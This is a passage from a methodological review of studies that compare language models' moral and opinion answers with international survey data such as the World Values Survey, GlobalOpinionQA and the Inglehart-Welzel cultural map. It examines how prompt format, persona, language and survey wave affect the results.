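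Large recent models also make countries too similar. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, all four models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size, and the average correlation with the real pattern was between 0.23 and 0.33. The form of the question probably explains part of the contrast with the exaggeration in the Russian example, since Eriksson and colleagues asked for a society's average rating instead of one person's answer. Grief-Albert and colleagues found exaggerated differences between American groups when post-trained models answered as individual members of those groups.

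Both 2026 studies suggest that models' answers about a country are based partly on its reputation. The four large models did best on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about cultural differences in these behaviours. Qwen did well on trust in institutions, which has a large literature, and poorly on how safe people feel walking alone after dark, which few people outside a country discuss. When a country's reputation is accurate, a model that relies on it will give the same answers as one that has learned the survey results. Only questions on which the reputation and the survey disagree can distinguish these models, and sex between unmarried people in Russia appears to be one such question. Wang concludes that agreement with national averages alone cannot show whether a model has learned survey results or stereotypes.

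### Uneven coverage and missing dates

Durmus and colleagues tested a single model from 2023, and the later studies that broaden the evidence use other questions or measures. A country's similarity score also depends partly on which questions its people answered, because Pew put most of its questions to only a few countries. Ryan and colleagues kept only the 245 questions that all seven of their chosen countries had answered.

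GlobalOpinionQA has no dates, which is its most serious limit for dating a model's views. Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023) lists four columns: the question, each country's answers, the options, and which of the two surveys the question came from. The dataset therefore presents answers from different years as if people had given them at the same time. The question about unmarried sex matches a Pew question that Sterbenz's *These Charts Show How The World Feels About 8 Moral Issues* dates to 2013, while the World Values Survey answers run up to 2022.

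Pew has repeated its moral questions since 2013, and disapproval has generally declined, though by different amounts on different issues (National Catholic Reporter, 2026). A model that seems too permissive for a country in GlobalOpinionQA might therefore match opinion in that country ten years later. A model prompted to answer as a country's population could instead reflect older opinions, because a country's reputation can outlast the opinions behind it and the model might rely on that reputation.

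## Moral questions from the World Values Survey

Only a small part of OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA deals with right and wrong, but the World Values Survey (WVS) includes a set of questions about moral judgement. Some researchers have used them to see which countries' answers a model's own answers resemble. Others have tested whether a model can predict how people in a given country would answer.

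### The "justifiable" questions

In the seventh wave, WVS respondents rated 19 kinds of behaviour from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). These included divorce, abortion, homosexuality, euthanasia, political violence, cheating on taxes and accepting bribes. Unlike the General Social Survey's abortion questions, the WVS questions are about the behaviour itself, not what the law should allow.

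People mostly judge the 19 behaviours strictly. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) averaged the answers of 55 countries over all 19 and got the equivalent of about 3 out of 10. The true figure is slightly higher, because they counted missing answers as 0, which is below the bottom of the scale. If 5 percent of a country's respondents give no answer and the rest average 5, this method gives the country an average of 4.75.

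Most studies that use these questions compare averages instead of response distributions. An average of 5.5 could mean everybody chose 5 or 6, or half the country chose 1 and the other half chose 10. On divisive questions such as abortion, a model can match a country's average without matching the views of many people there.

### How ten answers become a position on a map

Answers to the questions about homosexuality and abortion also help determine a country's position on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed to compare countries' values. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Secular societies put less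 weight on religion, authority and the traditional family, and are more accepting of abortion and divorce.

The map uses ten indicators. Two are the "justifiable" questions, and six others cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God and national pride. The remaining two are indexes, one built from the goals people choose for their country and the other from the qualities they want children to learn.

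Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, which the journal *PNAS Nexus* published in 2024, rebuilt the map from the answers of 393,536 people. They first put all ten indicators on a common scale by measuring how far each answer is from the average:

z = (answer − average answer) / standard deviation of the answers

They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of the ten z-scores that capture the most variation between respondents. After rotating the two strongest components, which makes them easier to interpret, they applied the map's standard rescaling. With w and v as the two sets of weights, a person's position is:

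x = 1.81 × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀) + 0.38

y = 1.61 × (v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v₁₀z₁₀) − 0.01

A country's position is the average of its people's positions. Tao and colleagues placed a model by putting its ten answers through the same formulas, then measured its straight-line distance to each of 107 countries.

The two coordinates capture only 39 percent of the variation in people's answers, and different answers can produce the same position, so a model can have the same position as a country without sharing its moral views. For example, strict answers on abortion move a model towards the traditional end, but saying that God is unimportant moves it back. The map is also a poor way to tell which era a model's views reflect, because each country's position is an average of its surveys from 2005 to 2022, and some countries' values changed over that period.

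### Where models land when the prompt names no country

Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024: GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. All five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, while GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.24 from Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan. Every model leaned strongly towards self-expression values. They differed more on the traditional-secular axis, with no trend from older to newer versions.

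The prompt began "You are an average human being" or a similar phrase, so these results are not quite the models' own views. Models that followed the prompt literally should have landed near the average respondent, whose z-scores are all zero and whose position is therefore about (0.38, −0.01). *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) gives the GPT position from the original study as (3.35, 0.50), about three units away. So either the models simulated the average human being very inaccurately, or the instruction had little effect and they mostly gave their default answers.

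Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test with 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, four Chinese models and AceGPT, which its developers post-trained on Arabic text. They could place ten of the models on the map, all on the self-expression side. This doesn't show that the models resemble Western countries, because their positions were widely scattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at (1.28, 0.39), GPT-4o-mini at (6.05, −1.72) and the Chinese model Qwen2.5-3B at (1.81, 3.96). The exact positions depend on the tone of the prompt.

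Tao and colleagues suggested that the lean might come from the English prompts, the mix of training text or the values of the American developers. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training text is the main cause, because models trained heavily on Chinese text leaned the same way as American ones. But they asked every question in English, so their results can't show how those models would answer in Chinese.

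The answers to individual moral questions are more informative than the map. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini all answered 10, the most permissive answer, when asked how justifiable homosexuality is. A country could average 10 only if every respondent gave that answer, so these models were more permissive than the average of any real population. Such an extreme answer, like concentrated answers to yes-or-no questions, is weak evidence of when or where the view came from. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad think safety training causes such refusals. If so, these comparisons will tend to lack model answers to the questions on which moral views differ most.

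On less contested matters, models' own judgements are close to those of Americans. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, had 727 Americans rate 144 short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral), and asked models for their own ratings. The correlation with the human averages was 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.97 for GPT-5. Memorisation can't fully explain this, because half the scenarios were new and the correlations for those were still between 0.89 and 0.95.

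A high correlation is fairly easy to get when the scenarios range from helping people to harming them, because a model only has to tell good acts from bad ones. GPT-5's ratings were still typically off by about one point, whereas the averages from two random halves of the human sample differed by 0.23. Moral views shift on questions that divide people, so a test made up largely of clear cases can't show which side of a shift a model is on.

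### What changes when the prompt names a country

Tao and colleagues also used a population prompt, which told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. The prompt brought GPT-4o's answers closer to those of 71 percent of the countries. The average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57 for GPT-4o, from 2.69 to 1.65 for GPT-4, and only from 2.39 to 2.11 for GPT-3.

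Part of this improvement may need little knowledge of the countries. The models start near one edge of the map, far from most of the world, so any move towards the middle will reduce the average distance. A fairer baseline would be a guess that puts every country at the world average.

The results for single countries show that a model's default answers can be close to a population's even when it imitates that population poorly, and the reverse. GPT-4o's default answers, given as an average human being, were 0.20 units from Finland's, but its answers as an average Finn were 2.43 units away. For Jordan, its default answers were 4.10 units away, and its answers as a Jordanian were only 0.36 away.

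*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) tested newer models and compared several ways of mentioning a country. It used 101 WVS questions, 24 of them on morality and worldview, and respondents from 13 countries. The baseline prompt asked in English for the model's own view, without mentioning a country or an average human. Three additions were then tested: "I am from Jordan" (or another country), an instruction to answer as if from Jordan, and a request to predict how someone from Jordan would answer. The table shows how much closer each addition brought the model's answers to those of the country's people, on a scale from 0 to 1.

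| Model | User says where they are from | Model plays someone from the country | Model predicts the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Every model except Claude answered most accurately when asked for a prediction. Claude did about equally well with all three types of prompt. Role play is therefore a poor test of what most of these models know. Gemini's figures are less certain than the others because it gave usable answers to only 79 percent of the prediction prompts.

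When a user merely mentioned a country, GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.166 on average but ended up only 0.007 closer to that country's opinions. Most of the movement was either away from those opinions or past them. The moral view a model gives as its own can therefore change with what the user has told it, without becoming much more like the views of people in the user's country.

The gains look small partly because of the scoring. Each model had to choose one option, and Wedgwood and colleagues compared that choice with the country's whole distribution of responses. No single answer can match that distribution when a country is divided, so an unknown part of GPT-5.4's average distance of 0.270 after predicting comes from the one-answer format rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge.

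As on the map, naming a country helped most where the model's own view was furthest from local opinion. Jordan had the largest gain for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.025 for the United States and 0.010 for Great Britain, where Wedgwood and colleagues say less adjustment was needed. This supports the finding that models lean towards Western views, and the prompt used to get the model's own view was cleaner than the one Tao and colleagues used.

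The gain also varied by subject. GPT-5.4's predictions were 0.187 closer to local opinion on religion and science, but only 0.076 closer on morality and worldview, about the same as its overall gain. Being able to predict how religious a country is evidently doesn't let a model predict the country's moral judgements equally well.

Models built for a particular region did no better. When asked to predict opinion in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, Jais-2-8B, an Arabic model, moved 0.022 further from it, while GPT-5.4 moved 0.114 closer. Jais is a small model, though, so the comparison doesn't show that regional training is useless.

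### Testing knowledge of one behaviour at a time

Researchers can also check each behaviour in each country, rather than combining answers into a map. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues did this with early, small models such as GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM, none with more than 774 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They compared the probability a model gave to a sentence such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" with the probability it gave to the same sentence ending in "never justifiable". They repeated this with four other pairs of terms, such as "right" and "wrong", and averaged the differences to get a moral score for the country.

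The models' scores for a behaviour barely differed between countries. On a scale from −1 to 1, their variance across countries averaged between 0.004 and 0.021, compared with 0.075 in the WVS. These figures depend on how the researchers scaled the probabilities, so they are only a rough guide to the size of the problem. A better test is to correlate the variance in the models' scores for each behaviour with the variance in the WVS. The correlations were slightly negative for all five models, so their scores did not tend to vary more on the behaviours that divide countries most.

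The same group tested more than 20 models in a second study. In it, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, correlated models' scores with the WVS and with a 2013 Pew survey of 39 countries on eight moral issues. Some of the results were:

| Model | Correlation with the WVS | Correlation with Pew, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
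| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 0.5B | −0.41 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The researchers conclude that larger size and post-training can improve the match. Gemma's result fits this conclusion, but Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, also post-trained and much larger, scored close to zero. The strongly negative results suggest a fault in the method. A model whose probabilities were unrelated to moral opinion would score around zero, so a correlation of −0.60 probably means that the probabilities track moral opinion in reverse. The wording of the sentences could cause this if a model assigns one ending a higher probability for reasons unrelated to morality.

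GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini matched the surveys much better, but they were tested differently. OpenAI's interface didn't supply the probabilities, so the researchers asked these two models to state a number from −1 to 1. Meister and colleagues found that GPT-4's stated answers were far more accurate than its token probabilities. The GPT-4o models' better results could therefore come from the method as much as from better knowledge.

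The correlations in this study pool all countries and behaviours, so even a high one wouldn't prove that a model captures how countries differ. Suppose people nearly everywhere condemn bribery more than divorce. A model that rated bribery worse than divorce, but gave every country the same scores, would still correlate positively with the survey. To test whether a model captures differences between countries, researchers have to compare countries on a single behaviour.

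Comparing a model's correlations with the two surveys doesn't show which era its views reflect either. Pew's answers are several years older than those of the seventh WVS wave, but the surveys also differ in their lists of behaviours and their scales, so a higher correlation with Pew doesn't mean that a model reflects the views of 2013.

### Whether models misjudge non-Western moral views

The main evidence that they do comes from *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract on the work, reports that models describe the moral values of Western societies more accurately than those of other populations, especially in the Middle East. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), an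 article for the psychology news site PsyPost, describes the study's design.

The human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who rated statements from 1 to 5 rather than judging behaviours such as abortion. The statements covered six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewards according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Zewail and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would respond, and ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models. The study therefore measures how well the models predict other people's moral views, not the models' own views.

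The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries and underestimated equality and purity in most countries. The overall error was largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Zewail and colleagues surveyed people and prompted models in local languages in nine countries, and also found that the models underestimated non-Western concerns. A different questionnaire, covering 63 countries, gave a similar result.

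A model that underestimates concern about purity predicts that people are less strict than they are. Durmus and colleagues found the opposite error when their model greatly overstated Russian disapproval of unmarried sex. Models evidently don't portray every non-Western country as more traditional than it is.

The result for the Middle East is also hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's almost exact placement of Jordan on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The map relies partly on religion, where models seem to be accurate, and errors on its ten indicators can cancel out. The WVS also uses representative samples, whereas Zewail and colleagues collected their main data online, where respondents may be more educated and more connected to the rest of the world than their compatriots. They adjusted for age and sex, but that wouldn't remove a difference in education.

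Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues point out that people in different countries may also use rating scales differently. If Nigerians choose the top of a scale more readily than Canadians do, regardless of the statement, a model that does not account for this difference will appear to underestimate Nigerians' moral concern.

Another possible explanation is that models underestimate differences between countries in general, as Eriksson and colleagues found for everyday norms. A model that does this will overestimate the lowest countries' scores and underestimate the highest. If people in Nigeria and Morocco really do report more moral concern than Americans and Canadians, this would produce the pattern that Zewail and colleagues found, without any separate bias against non-Western countries.

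Dillion and colleagues take a more favourable view of the knowledge encoded in models, and argue that some of the apparent failures come from bad prompts. They are replying to critics who say that models' answers are too uniform and change too easily with the wording, and they don't directly address the study by Zewail and colleagues.

Their international evidence comes from the 2022 round of the International Social Survey Programme, which asked people in 32 countries about family and gender roles. They used 38 questions about moral beliefs to test GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The survey's organisers released the combined data after both models' training cutoffs, so the models can't have memorised the data, though they may have seen results from earlier rounds.

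Asking either model the same question 500 times reproduced people's response distributions worse than any other method. Asking the model to state the percentage of people who would give each response worked much better. The best method by Wasserstein distance was usually a blend of these stated percentages and a bell curve built from the model's estimates of the average and the spread. In the tests with American scenarios, however, stated percentages worked well for GPT-5 but poorly for GPT-3.5 and Qwen3 32B.

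These results are good evidence that repeated questioning understates how well models can predict disagreement within a country. They are weaker evidence about how well models predict differences between countries. Across all pairs of country and question, the correlation between predicted and real averages was 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama, but a model could achieve much of this correlation by predicting which statements people everywhere tend to agree with. When Dillion and colleagues combined the countries and compared only the questions, the correlations were slightly higher, at 0.68 and 0.52.

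The errors for individual countries didn't follow a simple divide between Western and non-Western countries. GPT-4.1 estimated average opinion best in the United States and worst in a group that included Denmark, France and Japan. Llama did best in a group that included India, South Africa and the United States. But when Llama imitated individual respondents based on their age, sex, religion and other details, its predictions were among the least accurate for India and South Africa and among the most accurate for Iceland, Germany and the Netherlands. Part of this reversal may be because individuals are harder to predict in countries where opinion is more divided.

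The survey included no Arab country and only one in Africa, so it barely covers the regions where Zewail and colleagues found the largest errors. Better prompts may not remove those errors. Dillion and colleagues mainly improved estimates of how much opinions vary around the average. Zewail and colleagues had already asked for the average person's answer and found that the average was wrong.

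## Whether the answers are stable enough to compare

A model's answer to a survey question can change with details unrelated to morality, such as which option comes first. People's answers also depend on wording and order, but pollsters try to keep both the same from one survey to the next. Researchers who survey models each choose their own format. If a change of format shifts a model's answers by more than the difference between two countries or two decades, the answers can't show which country or decade the model resembles.

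### Changing the format of the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the two sizes directly. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, all with four ordered options and answers from the same 15 countries. They varied whether the options were listed in ascending or descending order, and whether the model replied with an option's number or its full text. Neither change affects what a question means.

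On a scale from 0 to 1, the differences between countries had a standard deviation of 0.114. The format changes significantly altered every model's answers, and the average shift was often larger than 0.114.

That is only about a third of a step on a four-option question, so modest inconsistency in a model's answers can move it past several countries. Shifts in public moral opinion are often no bigger. Changing the layout of a question can move a model's answers about as far as American opinion on abortion moved between 2019 and 2024, about 0.11 in Gallup's polls.

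Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from particular countries. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. When software used real survey answers to improve the prompt, the ratio fell to 1.94, so another country's answers were still a better guess on average than the models' answers. Part of the gap probably comes from making the models pick a single option.

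They conclude that models' survey answers depend largely on how researchers ask for them, and that a narrow experiment can give a misleading picture of a model's values. They don't claim that such surveys are worthless, but they recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and try to disprove their own results.

The way a model generates its answer can matter more than the layout. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 WVS questions to four small models and measured the average squared difference from each country's answers. Western countries differed from one another by 0.009 to 0.024 on this measure, and Germany differed from Iran by 0.069. Mistral 7B's answers differed from those of the United States by 0.022 when it explained its reasoning first and Libovický sampled its answers at random. When it always chose the most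 probable next word instead, the difference rose to 0.188, more than twice the difference between Germany and Iran.

Some of that increase arises because a single answer will usually be further from a country's average than the mean of many answers. But the prompt also mattered. Without the reasoning step, Mistral's most probable answers were only 0.094 from the American ones.

Even Mistral's close match with the United States was partly superficial. People's opinions on different questions tend to be related. Someone who wants a larger role for religion, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions went together. The patterns in real countries differed from each other by between 0.64 and 0.95, while Mistral's differed from that of the United States by 1.62.

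### Preferences for a word, a position or a verdict

A model with a settled view should give opposite yes-or-no answers when asked whether it approves of an act and whether it opposes it, but models often give the same answer to both. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) investigated the causes by testing ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, with different amounts of reasoning, on 20 moral dilemmas about subjects such as assisted dying and harming one person to save others.

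Let p₊ be the probability that a model supports an act when "yes" expresses support ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ the probability when "no" does ("Do you oppose?"). Then:

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

A model whose answers support the act however the question is worded has a stance of 1 and a bias of 0. A model that answers "no" to every wording has a stance of 0 and a bias of −1.

A bias could come from the word or from its position, so Huang also reversed the order of "yes" and "no". The average of the biases in the two orders gives the effect of the word, and half the difference between them gives the effect of position. With its reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first, of which −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the last option. These figures imply a bias of −0.49 when "no" came first.

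GPT-5.6-Luna appeared almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and balanced their order, the model favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. Shuffling the options, the usual precaution, doesn't remove this kind of bias. There is also no standard correction, because the mix of biases differed between models.

The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, and they disappeared where its view was clear. If models are also nearly undecided on the issues that divide the public, where moral shifts occur, format will matter most on those issues, though Huang did not test this. Longer reasoning often reduced the biases, and Claude Opus 5 had only small ones at its maximum reasoning setting.

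Numerical ratings were much more consistent. Huang had the models rate each course of action using 24 versions of the question that differed in wording or scale, and the ratings typically varied by about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. This suggests that the WVS's ten-point "justifiable" questions are safer to use with models than the General Social Survey's yes-or-no abortion question.

### Rewording the scenario and the instructions

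Survey questions are short, but people usually describe moral problems to a chatbot at length, and how they tell the story can affect the verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or nobody was at fault. The researchers then changed either the story or the instructions and counted how often the verdict changed.

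| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three repeats did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| An added cue, such as "everyone I talked to" agrees | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No instructions at all | 55.0% |

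Trivial edits to a story changed the verdicts no more than asking again did. Retelling the story from another point of view, such as in the third person, changed about a quarter of the verdicts, although two reviewers who checked 100 of the altered stories agreed that all of them kept the original conflict.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the instructions matter more than the way the story is told, but their sample exaggerates the difference. They tested instructions on a smaller sample with equal numbers of stories for each verdict, whereas more than half the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party. Those verdicts were the most stable, so the smaller sample had a larger share of less stable ones.

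Moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the conversation, changed 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11 percent of Claude's. Even with extended reasoning, 19.4 percent of reasoning models' verdicts still changed when the instructions changed.

### Forced choices and refusals

Leaving out a neutral option can create an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality, after making it choose between saving people in one country or another. Khan and colleagues asked about the same countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint and also found unequal values. When they added a midpoint for "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time, giving all 11 countries equal value.

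The neutral answer isn't necessarily the truer one, because developers may have trained the model to say that all lives are equal, and some leaning could still affect what it does when it can't stay neutral. To compare a model with the public, it makes sense to give it the same options the survey's respondents had.

Refusals cause a different problem because they remove questions from the comparison. Suppose a model's distance from a country is 0.05 on eight uncontroversial questions and 0.50 on two divisive ones. Its alignment score over all ten is 0.86. If the model refuses the two divisive questions and the researchers leave them out, the score rises to 0.95 without any change in the model's views. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer questions about abortion and homosexuality.

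Researchers can avoid refusals by changing the questions, but this weakens the comparison with people. Libovický left out WVS questions about income, health and personal experience, and made others less personal, for example by replacing "your life" with "human life", although the survey's respondents had answered the original versions. A better approach is to report how often each model refused, and on which subjects, alongside its score.

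### What stays the same

Other experiments have found more stability. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, about 24 political and social issues. They asked again in four ways: with an argument against the model's position, with arguments for both sides, with the question reversed, and in the languages of the countries concerned. The model's stance never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue.

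That figure, 55 percent, may understate how stable the models were. Of the 139 changes that Alali and colleagues counted, 82 came after they added arguments to the prompt, and changing an answer in response to an argument is not a measurement error. Reversing the question changed only 27 of the 216 stances, and none of GPT-4o's or DeepSeek's.

However, some features of the study make the models' answers look more stable than they are. Alali and colleagues settled each stance by majority vote over three paraphrases, which hides some disagreement, and two small models could not take the language test. They also recorded only which side a model took, so its support could weaken a great deal without counting as a change. Stability also varied by subject. Eight of the nine models kept the same stance on equal rights for women throughout, while all nine changed at least once on whether religion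 should have a role in politics and social life.

Values also persist when a model plays different people. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) gave seven models two questionnaires on morals and values, and had each model answer as 200 randomly generated people who differed in age, religion, country and other details. About 60 percent of the responses fell on a single option. A model's ranking of values was also much the same with and without a persona, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98.

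Lee and colleagues also report correlations above 0.99 between three separate sets of 200 personas. This is much weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because averages over 200 random personas would be nearly the same each time even if every persona strongly affected the answers.

Persistence was strongest for harm and fairness, where about 90 percent of responses fell on two adjacent options, compared with 66 percent for authority and 62 percent for purity. Changing the persona's religion moved the average score for tradition, on a six-point scale, from 2.48 for non-religious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox Christian ones. Persistence is therefore weaker on the subjects where populations differ most. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

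### Stable rankings, unstable levels

These results are compatible with the large format effects because they mostly concern which side a model takes or how it ranks things. Rankings and correlations can stay the same even when every answer changes. For example, adding the same amount to every score affects neither.

The table gives an invented example in which each population has an average answer to a moral question, from 0 (strict) to 1 (permissive). The model's answer is 0.90 when the permissive option comes first and 0.78 when it comes last. This shift of 0.12 is close to the one Khan and colleagues used as their benchmark.

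| Population | Average answer | Distance from 0.90 | Distance from 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, 2020 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Country B, 2020 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Country C, 2020 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Country C, 2010 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Country C, 2000 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Among the 2020 surveys, the model is closest to country C, then B, then A in both formats, so a study comparing countries would report a stable result. But a study comparing dates would not, because the closest survey year for country C is 2020 in one format and 2010 in the other.

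The countries in this example are far apart. Real countries are often closer together, so a change of format can also reorder similar countries, such as the United States and Britain, while leaving the contrast between the United States and Jordan intact. Successive surveys of one country are usually closer still, so a claim about a model's closest survey year needs more evidence of stability than a claim that its answers are broadly Western. A high correlation between two prompts isn't enough. Researchers would have to show that the closest year stays the same when they change the format.

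In one test, Lee and colleagues put the items of the moral questionnaire in random order, which changed the model's scores and part of their ranking. Measured relative to the model's average rating, harm fell from 0.60 to 0.14 and authority rose from −0.54 to −0.08. Harm and purity remained the two highest of the five concerns, but loyalty to one's group dropped from third place to last. Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between results from the two orders. The five averages they print correlate at only about 0.49, so the higher figure presumably comes from more detailed data.

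### Whether multiple-choice answers predict free writing

Few people give chatbots a questionnaire, so survey results matter more if they predict what a model writes in ordinary use. In *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, Benkler, Friedman and colleagues (2023) scored free text against the WVS. They told text-davinci-003 to answer interview questions as, for example, a 40-year-old German woman. A second model judged whether each reply supported, contradicted or was neutral towards statements based on five WVS items, such as "Abortion is never justifiable". The researchers combined these judgements into a score on a scale from traditional to secular values.

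The model's replies were generally more traditional than the answers of the people it was imitating. On a scale from about −3 to 3, the typical error ranged from 0.16 for Venezuelans to 2.18 for Japanese people. Because text-davinci-003 never answered the multiple-choice versions, these results don't show that free text and multiple choice disagree. The main comparison also used replies to a single question about a person's fundamental beliefs, which may invite talk of faith and tradition. The second model also made scoring errors, such as judging that "God is moderately important to me" contradicted both the statement that God is very important and the statement that God is irrelevant.

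Huang compared the formats within the same models. When asked to state a decision on each dilemma in their own words, the models gave one in 97.5 percent of replies. These decisions correlated strongly with the models' numerical ratings (median 0.87 across dilemmas), and they matched the yes-or-no answers equally well once Huang balanced out the biases. Closed questions can therefore predict which dilemmas a model will judge more favourably, but a correlation is again weak evidence of exactly how favourable those judgements will be.

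Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found much less agreement when they gave models only the story, without asking for a verdict. The models gave no verdict in 21 percent of cases, and the share of replies blaming the narrator fell from 38.2 percent to 9.2 percent. Some of the disagreement comes from sorting free text into five categories, since two human readers agreed on the category only 66 percent of the time. They agreed 89 percent of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, so the drop in blame is probably real.

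The two results probably differ because Huang told the models to decide, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva left them free not to. A careful survey can predict what a model will say when someone asks for its judgement, but it is a poor guide to what the model will say when a user simply describes a quarrel, because the model will often offer sympathy and practical advice instead of a verdict.

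## Countries, languages and survey waves in one study

Most studies described so far compared models with surveys from one period, or treated surveys from several years as if they had the same date. In a paper published by the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, Liu and colleagues asked directly which period's opinions models reflect. They also compared models with 66 countries and regions and tested whether the prompt's language makes a difference.

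### The questions and the prompt

The seventh wave of the World Values Survey (WVS) has about 259 questions. Liu and colleagues removed those that have a correct answer, ask about personal experience or only make sense for someone with a nationality, such as how risky it is to take a bribe "in this country". That left 144, which they used to compare countries and languages. To compare periods, they used the 75 suitable questions that appeared in all of waves 5 (2005–2009), 6 (2010–2014) and 7 (2017–2022). Going back one more wave would have left only 48.

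The paper's text mentions seven models, but its tables list eight: Aya 23 35B, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. All eight had gone through post-training.

The models gave stated distributions. Each prompt began with five worked examples that showed how to write a percentage for every answer option. The percentages were random, and the prompt told the model not to follow them. It then asked for the distribution for a new question, based on the model's "understanding of how humans may respond". Like an own-view prompt, this prompt names no population, but it asks about people rather than the model's own opinion, which affects how to interpret every result in the study.

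### Which countries the answers resembled

GPT-5 had the highest average alignment score across the 66 countries and regions, at 0.862. Liu and colleagues give the most country-level detail on DeepSeek-R1, which scored 0.897 against the United States and 0.895 against Chile, but only 0.788 against Myanmar and 0.786 against Egypt. The model's six best matches also included Slovakia, Mongolia, Northern Ireland and Canada. China was among its six worst, although DeepSeek is a Chinese company and the model handles Chinese well.

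Liu and colleagues suggest that the models resemble Americans, Canadians and Chileans because so much online text is in English and Spanish. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain Slovakia and Mongolia. Another possibility is that opinion in some countries is close to the world average, so any moderate set of answers will match it fairly well.

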